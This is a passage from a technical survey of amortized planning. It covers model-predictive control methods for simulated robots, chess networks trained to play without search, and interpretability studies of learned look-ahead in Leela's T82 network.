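$$-(a-1)^2-\lambda a^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

Penalty weights of 0, 0.1, 1 and 9 give actions of 1, 0.91, 0.5 and 0.1. If the value function is right, moving towards 1 lets the policy improve on the planner. But the planner rarely tries actions near 1, so the value function's high estimate there may be wrong, and the penalty limits how far the policy moves towards 1 because of it.

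PO-MPC normally uses another network for π<sub>plan</sub>, which learns a summary of the planner's recorded outputs. These outputs come from many stages of training and are often inconsistent, so a summary gives the policy a steadier target.

The experiments compare three weights with TD-MPC2 and BMPC on the seven dog and humanoid tasks and on HumanoidBench, a harder set of tasks in which each action consists of 61 numbers. The planner stays on in all these tests. The combined scores average the middle half of the results.

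| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 9 | BMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and humanoid, combined | 886 | 940 | 939 | 938 | 936 |
| HumanoidBench, combined | 255 | 532 | 723 | 744 | 590 |
| HumanoidBench: pole | 142 | 338 | 960 | 908 | 775 |
| HumanoidBench: slide | 174 | 451 | 733 | 620 | 314 |
| HumanoidBench: simple balancing | 66 | 69 | 363 | 690 | 87 |

On the dog and humanoid tasks, giving the planner any weight helped, and the exact weight hardly mattered. On HumanoidBench, weights of 1 and 9 did best, while 0.1 did worse than BMPC overall. With only five runs per task, some of the differences are uncertain, but the advantage on the slide task is large compared with the variation between runs.

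Serra-Gomez and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposite failures. With too little weight on the planner, the policy drifts towards actions that were rare in the value function's training data, and the value estimates get worse. With too much, the policy settles early on one of the planner's behaviours and stops proposing alternatives. A policy trained only to imitate the planner is also not directly rewarded for improving on it. Unlike PO-MPC, BMPC uses recorded plans without the summary network, but adding that network left average results similar or slightly better, so its absence probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

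Training the summary network with forward KL gave broader coverage, which helped at low weights with climbing stairs, a task that needs exploration. Forward KL did worse at simple balancing, which needs precision.

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) builds on TD-M(PC)², a method that penalizes the policy for actions that are unlikely under the stored planner distribution. The paper changes the policy's objective, the value function's training target, and the value the planner uses at the end of each plan.

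### When old plans stop being useful

PO-MPC normally uses lazy reanalysis to keep its planner data current. Serra-Gomez and Moerland (2026), in *GEM-MPC*, keep the old plans but stop learning from those that no longer look helpful. For each stored plan, the system compares the estimated value of the planner's action, *a*<sub>plan</sub>, with the values of *N* actions from the network it is about to train. It keeps the plan only if

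$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{Q(z,a_i)/\lambda}\le e^{Q(z,a_{\text{plan}})/\lambda}$$

The exponentials weight the network's best actions more heavily. If λ is 1 and three samples have values of 1, 2 and 3, the planner's action must have a value of at least 2.31, which is above the samples' average of 2.

The share of plans that passed the filter soon fell below half and eventually reached about 20%. By the value function's current estimates, most of the recorded searches were therefore no longer useful for training the networks. Some of those estimates may be wrong, but the system scored higher with the filter than without it.

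GEM-MPC also has two policies that propose plans. One closely imitates the planner, and the other explores around it using PO-MPC's objective. Each guides its own MPPI search with half of the samples, and the robot follows the plan with the higher estimated score.

| System | Combined HumanoidBench score | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| PO-MPC without reanalysis | 697.0 | 6.4 |
| PO-MPC | 728.0 | 14.0 |
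| GEM-MPC | 762.5 | 9.2 |
| GEM-MPC without the filter | 738.9 | 8.3 |
| GEM-MPC with only the exploring policy | 605.0 | 7.0 |
| GEM-MPC with only the imitating policy | 667.5 | 6.8 |

Using both policies made more difference than the filter. The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily because the tasks vary widely in difficulty, so the saving in training time over PO-MPC is clearer than the gain in score. The planner still matters at run time, since it improves both sets of proposals and chooses between the results.

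### Planning only in unfamiliar states

All of these systems plan at every step. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, built Fast-TD-MPC, which plans only at some steps. They took trained TD-MPC2 systems, recorded the actions their planners chose, and trained a small network to imitate them with behaviour cloning. At run time, this network acts unless a test that takes little compute flags the current state as unusual, in which case MPPI takes over.

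The test measures how far the compressed state *z* is from the average state the student visited during calibration, allowing for how much those states vary in each direction. It takes about 0.2 milliseconds, compared with 26 milliseconds for a run of the planner. The table gives average results on DMControl, the suite that includes the dog and humanoid tasks.

| Controller | Score | Time per step (ms) |
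|---|---|---|
| Planner at every step | 820 | 27.3 |
| Planner with 64 samples instead of 512 | 639 | 26.9 |
| TD-MPC2's own policy | 560 | 1.9 |
| Distilled student | 623 | 1.6 |
| Student, with the planner on a fixed 20% of steps | 743 | 6.6 |
| Fast-TD-MPC, planning on 18% of steps | 785 | 6.5 |
| Fast-TD-MPC with a lower threshold | 823 | 12.2 |

TD-MPC2's planner outscores its policy by 260 points, and distillation recovers 63 of them. BMPC's policy came much closer to its planner. The two studies used different sets of tasks, but the training data may also explain part of the difference. Goh and colleagues cloned a finished planner, so their policy was trained mainly on states that a competent controller reaches. BMPC's policy was trained alongside its planner, and its data also included early mistakes.

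Planning on 18% of steps closes about four-fifths of the remaining gap between student and planner. It also beats planning on a fixed schedule that takes the same time per step. Most of the planner's benefit on these tasks therefore comes from a minority of states, and distance from familiar states is a reasonable way to find them.

The pattern varied in other simulated domains. In Meta-World, a set of object-handling tasks, the student succeeded 87% of the time and the planner 84%, so there was no reason to plan. In ManiSkill2, another set of object-handling tasks, the student succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 65% for the planner and 48% for TD-MPC2's own policy, although these figures are very uncertain. On a set of tasks with simulated muscles, a fixed schedule worked as well as the test.

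Goh and colleagues also disturbed the robots with noise, pushes and changes in gravity. On DMControl, the planner's score fell to 616 and the student's to 405. Fast-TD-MPC increased its planning from 18% to 45% of steps and scored 586, while taking half as long per step as the planner. However, the test reacts only after the robot has reached an unusual state, when it may be too late to recover. None of these experiments used a real robot.

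### Tree search as a teacher for robots

MPPI's three-step plans suit running and balancing, where a good value function can evaluate the state at the end of the plan. Packing a shelf is different because an early placement can leave no room for an object that comes much later. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (Saha, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared MPPI with tree search as teachers for such tasks.

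DISCO starts with a policy that can pick up and place single objects. During training, MCTS uses this policy to propose actions and a physics simulator to predict their outcomes. Because an object can be put in infinitely many places, the search begins with a few candidates in each state and adds more as it revisits that state. The policy learns from the resulting trees which actions are feasible, and a value function learns how often each one leads to success. Both then guide the next round of search.

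To test other teachers, the researchers replaced MCTS during training but kept the same method of acting afterwards. The table shows results on 15 new arrangements of objects.

| Teacher | Shelf packing: success | Stacking: success |
|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Beam search | 6.7% | 33.3% |
| MCTS | 80.0% | 66.7% |

Beam search keeps the 16 plans that have made the most progress, so it can discard a move that helps only later. In one stacking task, the robot had to place a mug first because it would support another object. MCTS found this move and gave it a value of 0.99, compared with 0.75 for the alternatives.

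On shelf packing, MCTS found an average of 463 successful plans during training, while MPPI found 12, so MPPI's student had far fewer successful examples to learn from. The number of examples doesn't fully explain the results, because a version of MCTS that never added new candidates found 133 plans, yet its student solved none of the new shelves. The variety of the examples probably matters too. These results concern long tasks with many distinct choices, and don't show that MCTS would be a better teacher for running.

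DISCO's trained system needs neither the simulator nor the search tree. On a real robot arm, it completed two of three shelf-packing trials and one of three table-clearing trials. The system still does a small optimization at run time, one action deep, although Saha and colleagues describe it as acting without search. It samples several actions from its policy, scores them with the value function and executes the best. This step makes a large difference on the new shelves, where the policy alone reached 46.7% after the last round of training, compared with 80.0% for the complete system.

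## Chess networks trained to play without search

Stockfish, the strongest chess program, searches a large tree of continuations before every move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of Stockfish's strength a network retains when it is trained on Stockfish's evaluations and plays without a tree search. Stockfish stayed fixed as the teacher, as in most of the MPC experiments, but the scale was far larger.

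### Fifteen billion evaluations

The public dataset ChessBench contains 15.3 billion move evaluations. Its positions, about 530 million different ones, come from 10 million human games played on Lichess. Stockfish 16 evaluated every legal move in each position, with 50 milliseconds per move. Run one after another, these searches would take about 8,900 days.

Stockfish scores moves in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted each score *c* to a chance of winning:

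$$\text{win \%}=\frac{100}{1+\exp(-0.00368208\,c)}$$

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, and an advantage of three pawns becomes 75%. The researchers divided this scale into 128 equal bins and trained networks to predict the bin. The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, with up to 270 million parameters. Memorizing positions would not have helped the networks much, because nearly every chess game soon reaches new positions. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions used for testing were in the training data.

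The researchers compared three training targets:

- *Action values.* The network receives a position and a move, and predicts Stockfish's value for that move. To play, it evaluates every legal move, and the program picks the highest.
- *State values.* The network receives only a position and predicts its value. To play, it evaluates the position after each legal move, and the program picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
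- *Behaviour cloning.* The network receives a position and predicts Stockfish's best move in a single pass.

The table shows relative Elo ratings for networks with 9 million parameters.

| Target | Trained on the same games | Trained on the same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | +492 | +252 |
| State values | +257 | +264 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0 | 0 |

A position has one state value and one best move but about thirty action values, so the same games give the action-value network about thirty times as many training examples. This explains its lead over the state-value network, since the lead disappears when both train on the same number of examples.

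Behaviour cloning stays about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best move alone carries too little information, and that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. The Hex network got this kind of information from training on visit counts. But the gap could also arise because the cloned network acts in one pass, while the other two compare all the legal moves at run time. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

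### Does comparing every move count as search?

Ruoss and colleagues describe their networks as playing without explicit search, meaning that no program explores a tree of moves and replies. The action-value system still searches one move deep, because it generates and scores every legal move, and ordinary code outside the network compares the scores to pick the best. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes the state-value version of this procedure as "emulating a search of depth 1".

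A tree search tests a move by examining the opponent's replies. The one-step comparison doesn't examine them, so it relies on the network's estimate to account for them. Nearly all the calculation of consequences happens during training, and only the final choice among about thirty numbers remains during play. The behaviour-cloning network skips this comparison too, because it predicts the move directly.

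Ruoss and colleagues' tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source project that recreated AlphaZero's method. Both engines' networks can play in one pass, with a one-step comparison, or with tree search. Their searches ran 400 simulations per move. Stockfish used 50 milliseconds per legal move, as in the training data.

| Engine | One pass | One-step comparison | Full search |
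|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela, T82 network | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16 and its largest student | not tested | 2,299 | 2,711 |

Comparing moves by looking one step ahead added 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. Lc0 (2024) puts the usual advantage on chess puzzles at about 150 points. Some of this gain may come from what the networks learned rather than from the comparison, because the one-pass version uses the network's move probabilities and the one-step version uses its value estimates.

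Full search added at least another 440 Elo points to each engine. The network distilled from Stockfish kept much of its chess skill but finished 412 points below it, so the Elo formula predicts that the network would score about 9% against Stockfish.

Removing search also cut the time per move by only about half. The largest student took an average of 57 milliseconds per move, while Leela, with a smaller network and its full search, took 116 milliseconds and was 559 points stronger.

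### Why the same network rates 2,895 and 2,299

The 270-million-parameter network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site it reached only 2,299, and the researchers used that figure to set the rating scale for their tournament.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" offers three explanations for why the network's Lichess rating is higher against humans than against programs. Humans often resign lost positions, while programs play on, so the network can still fail to win. Humans and programs on Lichess also rarely play each other, so the two sets of ratings may not be on the same scale. Finally, programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than humans do.

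Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online ratings are well above those from face-to-face tournaments, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. Blitz results probably overstate the networks' strength, since humans, unlike a network with a fixed computation, play better with more time to think.

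### Where the student fails

Some failures come mainly from the network's input rather than the lack of search. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the input describes only the current position, so the network can't detect an approaching repetition. The researchers' program resets a move's value to 50% if the move would complete the repetition, but it can't steer the game away from the repetition earlier.

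The network also has trouble finishing games it has nearly won. The training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or five. When several winning moves fall in the top bin, the network can switch between plans without completing any. The researchers' program therefore uses search to finish some won games. When the network's five best moves all score above 99%, the program checks those scores with Stockfish, a chess engine that searches. If Stockfish confirms them, the program plays whichever of the five moves Stockfish ranks highest.

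Strong chess players who reviewed the network's games found that most of its losses to other programs were due to one tactical blunder per game. In one game, the network favored capturing a knight with its rook and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish rated the opponent's as better. Once the capture was on the board, the network's evaluation agreed with Stockfish's, so a slightly deeper search with the same network might have avoided the mistake.

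The researchers also tested the 9-million-parameter network on Fischer random chess, which has the same rules but shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Its rating fell from 2,054 to 1,539. One would expect such a drop from an amortized optimizer in unfamiliar situations, based on Conjecture's essay. But the researchers tested only this network, the smallest of the main ones, and no search engine played the same opponents for comparison.

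Several obvious improvements had little effect. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points, but going to 270 million added only 40 more. Extra layers, which could in principle let a network carry out more steps of an internal search, also made little difference. With the parameter count held fixed, puzzle accuracy rose from 79.5% with 8 layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell back to 79.5% with 32. Giving Stockfish ten times longer to label each move didn't help a small student either, which suggests that the student was the limit, not the teacher. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation of Stockfish is still out of reach and may require a different network design.

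### A network designed for the chessboard

The Leela project had been working on such a design. Ruoss and colleagues' transformers read a position as a string of 77 characters. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the network one input for each of the 64 squares, and adds a component that adjusts how strongly the squares influence each other, depending on the position. For example, opposite corners are far apart, but a bishop can connect them along an open diagonal.

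A network with 191 million parameters was trained on the visit counts and results of Leela's self-play games, in which the search examined 600 positions per move. The table compares it with an older Leela network of about the same size and with the largest network distilled from Stockfish, whose rating is the reference point for the others.

| Network | One pass | One-step comparison | Puzzles solved, one pass | Puzzles solved, one-step |
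|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer | 2,374 | 2,466 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Older Leela network | 2,096 | 2,168 | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| Stockfish's student | not tested | 2,299 | not tested | 94.2% |

In a single pass, the Chessformer is 75 points stronger than Stockfish's student with its one-step comparison, slightly more than the two margins of error combined. It uses about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. The two networks learned from different teachers, so the design may not explain the whole difference. The comparison with the older Leela network is clearer evidence that the design matters. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the Chessformer is 270 points stronger in single-pass play, close to the 278 in the table. An intermediate version with roughly half the parameters was 179 points stronger.

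The Chessformer's advantage is smaller with search. Monroe and colleagues played 2,000 games between the two networks at each of three time limits, and the Chessformer led by 105 to 112 points. Search probably corrects some of the weaker network's mistakes, so having a better network improves play less. Draws may also narrow the rating gap, and the games used different openings from the tests without search.

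These were separate tournaments, so they don't show how much search adds to the Chessformer itself. The closest measurement is for T82, whose rating rose 566 points when it used 400 simulations instead of one pass. (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) identifies T82 as a transformer, although Ruoss and colleagues call it convolutional.) KataGo, the Go program, gained 1,762 points from 512 simulations. Chess networks may therefore keep more of their engines' strength without search, although draws make Elo gaps in the two games hard to compare.

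With search, Leela is close to the best engines. Versions with Chessformer networks beat Stockfish to win a knockout cup and two shorter events at the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), but Stockfish has stayed ahead in the main championship. It beat Leela 57.5 to 42.5 in the Season 28 final (Chessdom, *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*), and Leela did not reach the Season 29 final (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*).

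### Two mismatches

Leela's training prepares a network to guide a search. Miłosz and colleagues argue that this prepares it poorly for playing without one, for two reasons.

A search's visit counts are an imperfect guide to the best move for a player that doesn't search. Suppose a sacrifice wins by force if the player finds four difficult follow-up moves, and loses otherwise. A search can find all four, so it gives the sacrifice most of its visits. A network that finds each follow-up with probability 0.8 would win only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of these games. If a quiet move gives the network an expected score of 60%, it should play the quiet move, but training on the visit counts teaches it to sacrifice.

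The other mismatch is between the positions seen in training and those reached in play. Leela's training games were played with search, so a network playing without it reaches positions that were rare in its training data, as happens in behaviour cloning. DAgger would correct this mismatch, but its labels would still be moves chosen for a player with search.

Miłosz and colleagues address both problems with reinforcement learning. They started from BT4, a released Leela network that matches the 191-million-parameter Chessformer, and let it play against itself without any tree search. The value output gives a position a score *v*, equal to the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw. If move *a* leads from position *s* to *s*′, where the opponent is to move, its advantage is

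$$A(s,a)=\big(1-v(s')\big)-v(s)$$

If the player's expected score is 0.55 before the move and the opponent's is 0.35 after it, the advantage is (1 − 0.35) − 0.55 = 0.10. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely.

Left to itself, this process reinforces whatever the network already prefers. Without any restraint, the fine-tuned network put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence of four opening moves. The researchers therefore added a forward KL penalty:

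$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

In this direction, the penalty keeps moves that looked promising in past searches available for further trials. For comparison, the researchers also tried a reverse KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over all legal moves.

### Better at puzzles, barely stronger

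Fine-tuning took only 2,000 updates and about two million moves of self-play. The table gives results for single-pass play. In the self-play runs shown, the network also chose its training moves less randomly when its value output predicted the result with high confidence.

| Training | Puzzles | Puzzles rated 2,400 or more | Mate in four | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 93.9% | 60.0% | 77.2% | 0 |
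| Self-play, no penalty | 94.1% | 60.5% | 79.2% | +10 |
| Self-play, entropy bonus | 94.9% | 62.3% | 81.6% | −6 |
| Self-play, reverse KL | 94.8% | 62.7% | 81.3% | +16 |
| Self-play, forward KL | 94.9% | 62.7% | 81.4% | +12 |
| Supervised training on puzzles | 96.8% | 68.0% | not reported | −258 |

The gain in puzzle accuracy is small but clear, since the main test contained 100,000 puzzles. The evidence for greater playing strength is weaker. The self-play ratings have margins of error of about eight points, and each version was trained only once. The highest-rated version, which used forward KL without the adjustment for confidence, gained 17 points and scored 52% against the original network over 1,000 games. Luck probably contributed to its lead, since it was the best of many versions.

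The KL direction made no clear difference to strength, but it did affect which solutions the network remained likely to sample. On the hardest puzzles, the geometric mean of the probability of sampling the entire solution rose from 0.20 to 0.24 with forward KL, fell to 0.18 with reverse KL, and fell to 0.01 without a penalty. This mean drops sharply if even a few solutions become very unlikely.

Supervised training on puzzle solutions produced the network that was by far the best at solving puzzles and by far the worst at playing games, scoring only 22% against the original network. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the poor play to the mismatch between puzzle and game positions, which this training makes much worse. Every puzzle has a winning tactic, but most game positions don't, so the network may have learned to look for tactics where it should have played a quiet move.

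This result is also a reason to treat near-equal puzzle accuracy as poor evidence that a network has learned everything search contributes. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network solved 95.4% of puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, but AlphaZero was 171 Elo points stronger in the tournament.

### Only the near misses

Miłosz and colleagues then looked at the 6,840 puzzle positions where the original network chose a wrong move. They grouped these by the probability it had given the correct move, and counted how many the two KL-trained networks got right.

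| Original probability of the solution | Positions | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

Fine-tuning mostly promoted moves that were already close to being the original network's first choice, and it recovered no solution that network had ranked sixth or lower. This is consistent with the method, which can reward a move only after the network has sampled it. The KL penalty can keep a promising move likely enough to be sampled, but it can't make a move likely if the original network gave it almost no probability. A much longer run might recover more solutions, since 2,000 updates give unlikely moves few chances to be sampled.

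Comparing the original network's value outputs one move ahead would have found some of the moves it missed. In one puzzle, the network ranked a winning queen sacrifice third, but its value output gave an expected score of 100% after the sacrifice and no more than 62% after the alternatives. The value output favored the winning move in five of the six recovered puzzles that Miłosz and colleagues show in detail. They also cite evidence that a smaller Leela network computes some winning moves in its middle layers and then plays something else.

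Self-play therefore improves the policy partly by transferring knowledge already in the value output, though it transferred only some of that knowledge. On the 10,000-puzzle test that both papers used, fine-tuning with forward KL raised single-pass accuracy from 93.5% to 94.7%, while Monroe and colleagues' one-step comparison reached 97.2% without fine-tuning. The comparison also added 92 Elo points, more than five times the best gain from fine-tuning, but it needs about twenty network evaluations per move.

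## Look-ahead inside the Leela chess network

Leela's chess networks learn from the visit counts of a tree search, so they are well suited to studying what a network learns when it is trained to copy a planner's results. The network might perform part of the search in its layers, or it might rely on a very large stock of learned patterns. Most of the research concerns T82, one of the Leela transformers from the previous section.

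T82 has 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) note in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that it was trained on search results from an earlier Leela model. For each of the 64 squares, the network holds 768 numbers, called activations. In every layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes each square separately. The output layer scores a move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The researchers guessed that information about future moves would also be stored on the squares involved, so they looked for it there.

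### Choosing positions that need calculation

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line. They count each side's turn as one move, so the "third move" is the player's move after the opponent's reply. In their running example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

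To remove puzzles that simple patterns can solve, they discarded any in which a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's correct moves more than 10% probability. They kept only puzzles where T82 gave each of those moves at least 50% and the tiny network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

This selection makes look-ahead easier to find, but the results don't measure how often T82 uses it in ordinary positions. The selection also favors sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. Most of the effects described below are weaker in the other 17%.

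### Three lines of evidence

The first method, activation patching, tests whether the network's output depends on the information stored in a particular place. It runs the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, for example with one pawn removed. It then repeats the original run, but replaces the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the output changes a lot, the network was using information stored on that square.

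The alteration has to be subtle, so from a few hundred candidates per puzzle, the researchers chose one that made T82 abandon the winning move but hardly affected the tiny network. They measured the damage in log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, patching the most important other square in each puzzle reduced them by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%. In the running example, the most important square is the rook's future square h4 in the middle layers and the knight's square g6 in the last layers.

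An attention head computes a weight for every pair of squares, which sets how much information flows from one to the other. Attention ablation sets chosen weights to zero to test how much the network's output depends on that flow. One head, number 12 in layer 12 (L12H12), often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Removing that single weight reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

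Other heads follow the way particular pieces move, so rook heads connect squares a rook could travel between. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked information leaving its landing square through the rook heads. They did the same for knights and bishops. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. The network therefore seems to use the consequences of the third move as well as the move itself.

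The last method, probing, tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read something from a network's activations, without changing the network. This one receives the first move's landing square *t*₁ and gives every square *y* a probability of being the third move's landing square:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\right)$$

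Here *h* stands for a square's activations, *U*, *V* and *c* are learned, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. On puzzles it had not trained on, the probe found the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so most of the probe's accuracy must come from what the network learned in training.

The visit counts used to train Leela cover only moves in the current position, so nothing in its training requires the network to predict future moves. In contrast, *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess policy trained directly to look ahead.

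### Why one line is not a search

These results show look-ahead in T82, but internal search would also require the network to compare alternative lines. Jenner and colleagues examined a single line in each puzzle and state that they did not test for such comparisons.

A network could pass all three tests without comparing alternative plans. Suppose it has learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 is good when a rook can reach h4 and the king has no escape. To apply this rule, it must compute whether the rook can reach h4 and pass the result to g6. Patching h4 or cutting the connection between the two squares would then disrupt its choice of move, and a probe could find the future rook move.

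The output layer makes it harder to tell whether the network looks ahead. It scores every legal move and turns the scores into probabilities, so the network always compares candidates in a weak sense. An image classifier also scores every label and picks the highest, without searching. The chess network looks ahead only if it scores moves by working out where they lead.

### Seven moves ahead, and two lines at once

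*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the same methods to longer lines, including about 2,200 puzzles with seven-move solutions. Patching the landing square of the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, had a small effect in most groups of puzzles. A probe could sometimes find that square, but it did only slightly better than one trained on a random network, so seven moves is probably close to the limit. The evidence for the third and fifth moves is much stronger.

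When the opponent recaptures on the square the player has just moved to, head L12H12 carries information back from the player's next move, whether this happens at the start of the line or two moves later. This reuse looks more like a general procedure than a list of memorized positions. The mechanism is also quite specialized, since the head matters more for checkmates than for other tactics, and no single head stands out in three-move puzzles without a recapture.

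Cruz also tested whether T82 considers two lines at once. The test required puzzles in which the network assigned at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and predicted both continuations confidently. Only about 600 of four million puzzles qualified. In these, patching the third move of one line often raised the odds of the first move of the other.

This is good evidence that the network represents the continuations of two candidate moves in the same pass. It is weaker evidence that the network weighs them against each other, because the probabilities must sum to one. Suppose moves A and B each have a probability of 45% and the other moves share the remaining 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 1, B's probability falls to 23% and A's rises to 63%, although A's score has not changed. Cruz also found that L12H12 handled the two lines independently. It mixed them in a few handmade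 positions with two different checkmates, but such positions may never have occurred in training. The groups in this test contained only 36 to 111 puzzles each, and Cruz concludes that the results cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Another gap is that, although probes can find the opponent's replies, neither study found much direct effect from patching the squares of those replies when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves. In a forced line, the network may not need to consider the reply separately. A chess search usually has to consider it, because a move is only as good as its result against the best reply.

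### Playing strength layer by layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* uses a logit lens to track T82's move probabilities across its layers. This method takes the activations after a given layer, skips the contributions of the remaining layers, and feeds the result to the normal output layer, which gives a probability for every move. The researchers then had these partial networks play each other.

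| Read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2,268 |

Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 14 is the fifteenth and last. It adds 598 points, more than half the total gain from the first eleven layers. Strength begins to rise sharply at layer 12, where L12H12 brings back information about the third move. This timing fits the idea that look-ahead contributes to strength, but the output layer is also designed to read the last layer's activations, so the lens may miss useful information in earlier layers.

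In one puzzle, the winning move is a knight sacrifice that leads to mate. The sacrifice ranks first after layer 6, with 27%. A losing queen check overtakes it and reaches 49% after layer 9, and a rook move leads with 52% after layer 12. The sacrifice returns to first place after layer 13 and ends with 88%. The lens shows only which move is ahead at each depth. This sequence could come from a search that tries one candidate after another, or from simple rules, such as "queen checks are often good", taking effect before more complicated ones.

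### Solutions that disappear

In many puzzles, the correct move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the final output. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They included a puzzle only if T82 gave more than 50% to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so the network could have completed the line if it had started it.

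Sacrifices occur in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate. The network still solves 63.4% of the puzzles just before the final feed-forward step, so most of the reversals happen very late.

Look-ahead seems to work normally in these positions. Patching the third move's square produces the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Removing the single L12H12 weight again lowers the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In one forgotten mate in two, removing the weight reduces the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The probe finds the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

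In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output also rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. This comparison runs the network again on each resulting position, so it doesn't prove that the same evaluation was available during the original pass. But it helps explain why comparing moves one step ahead improves Leela's play so much.

When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution, so the search is not the cause of the errors either. The positions were probably absent from the training games, and the network applied preferences that work well in the positions it did train on. The last layer adds 598 Elo points overall, so it helps far more often than it hurts.

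### Steering against safe play

To find out what replaces the solutions, the researchers measured which kinds of move each layer favors. They took features such as king safety from an old version of Stockfish, which scores them with handwritten formulas. For a feature *c*, a layer's preference is the average change that its moves would bring about:

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big]$$

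π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) is the probability that layer ℓ gives move *m*, *s* is the current position, and *s<sub>m</sub>* is the position after the move. If a layer gives 40% to a sacrifice that reduces king safety by 50 points and 60% to a quiet move that adds 20, its preference for king safety is −8. Early and middle layers favor attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favor moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

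The researchers then steered the network by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations to shift its move choices in a chosen direction. Their best setting acted at layer 13 and reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 newly solved and 129 newly failed. Steering in random directions had a much smaller effect.

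This supports the explanation that a preference for safe play overrides the solutions, but the 71.7% figure probably overstates the evidence for it. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set for which the lens had shown no solution at any layer. Winning puzzle moves are often aggressive, so making the network more aggressive will solve some puzzles regardless of what it had already computed.

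### How look-ahead can matter without deciding the move

Look-ahead can be intact and still be outweighed by another preference. Suppose the network is choosing between a sacrifice and a quiet move, and look-ahead adds 3 to the score of the sacrifice while a general preference for safety adds 4 to the score of the quiet move.

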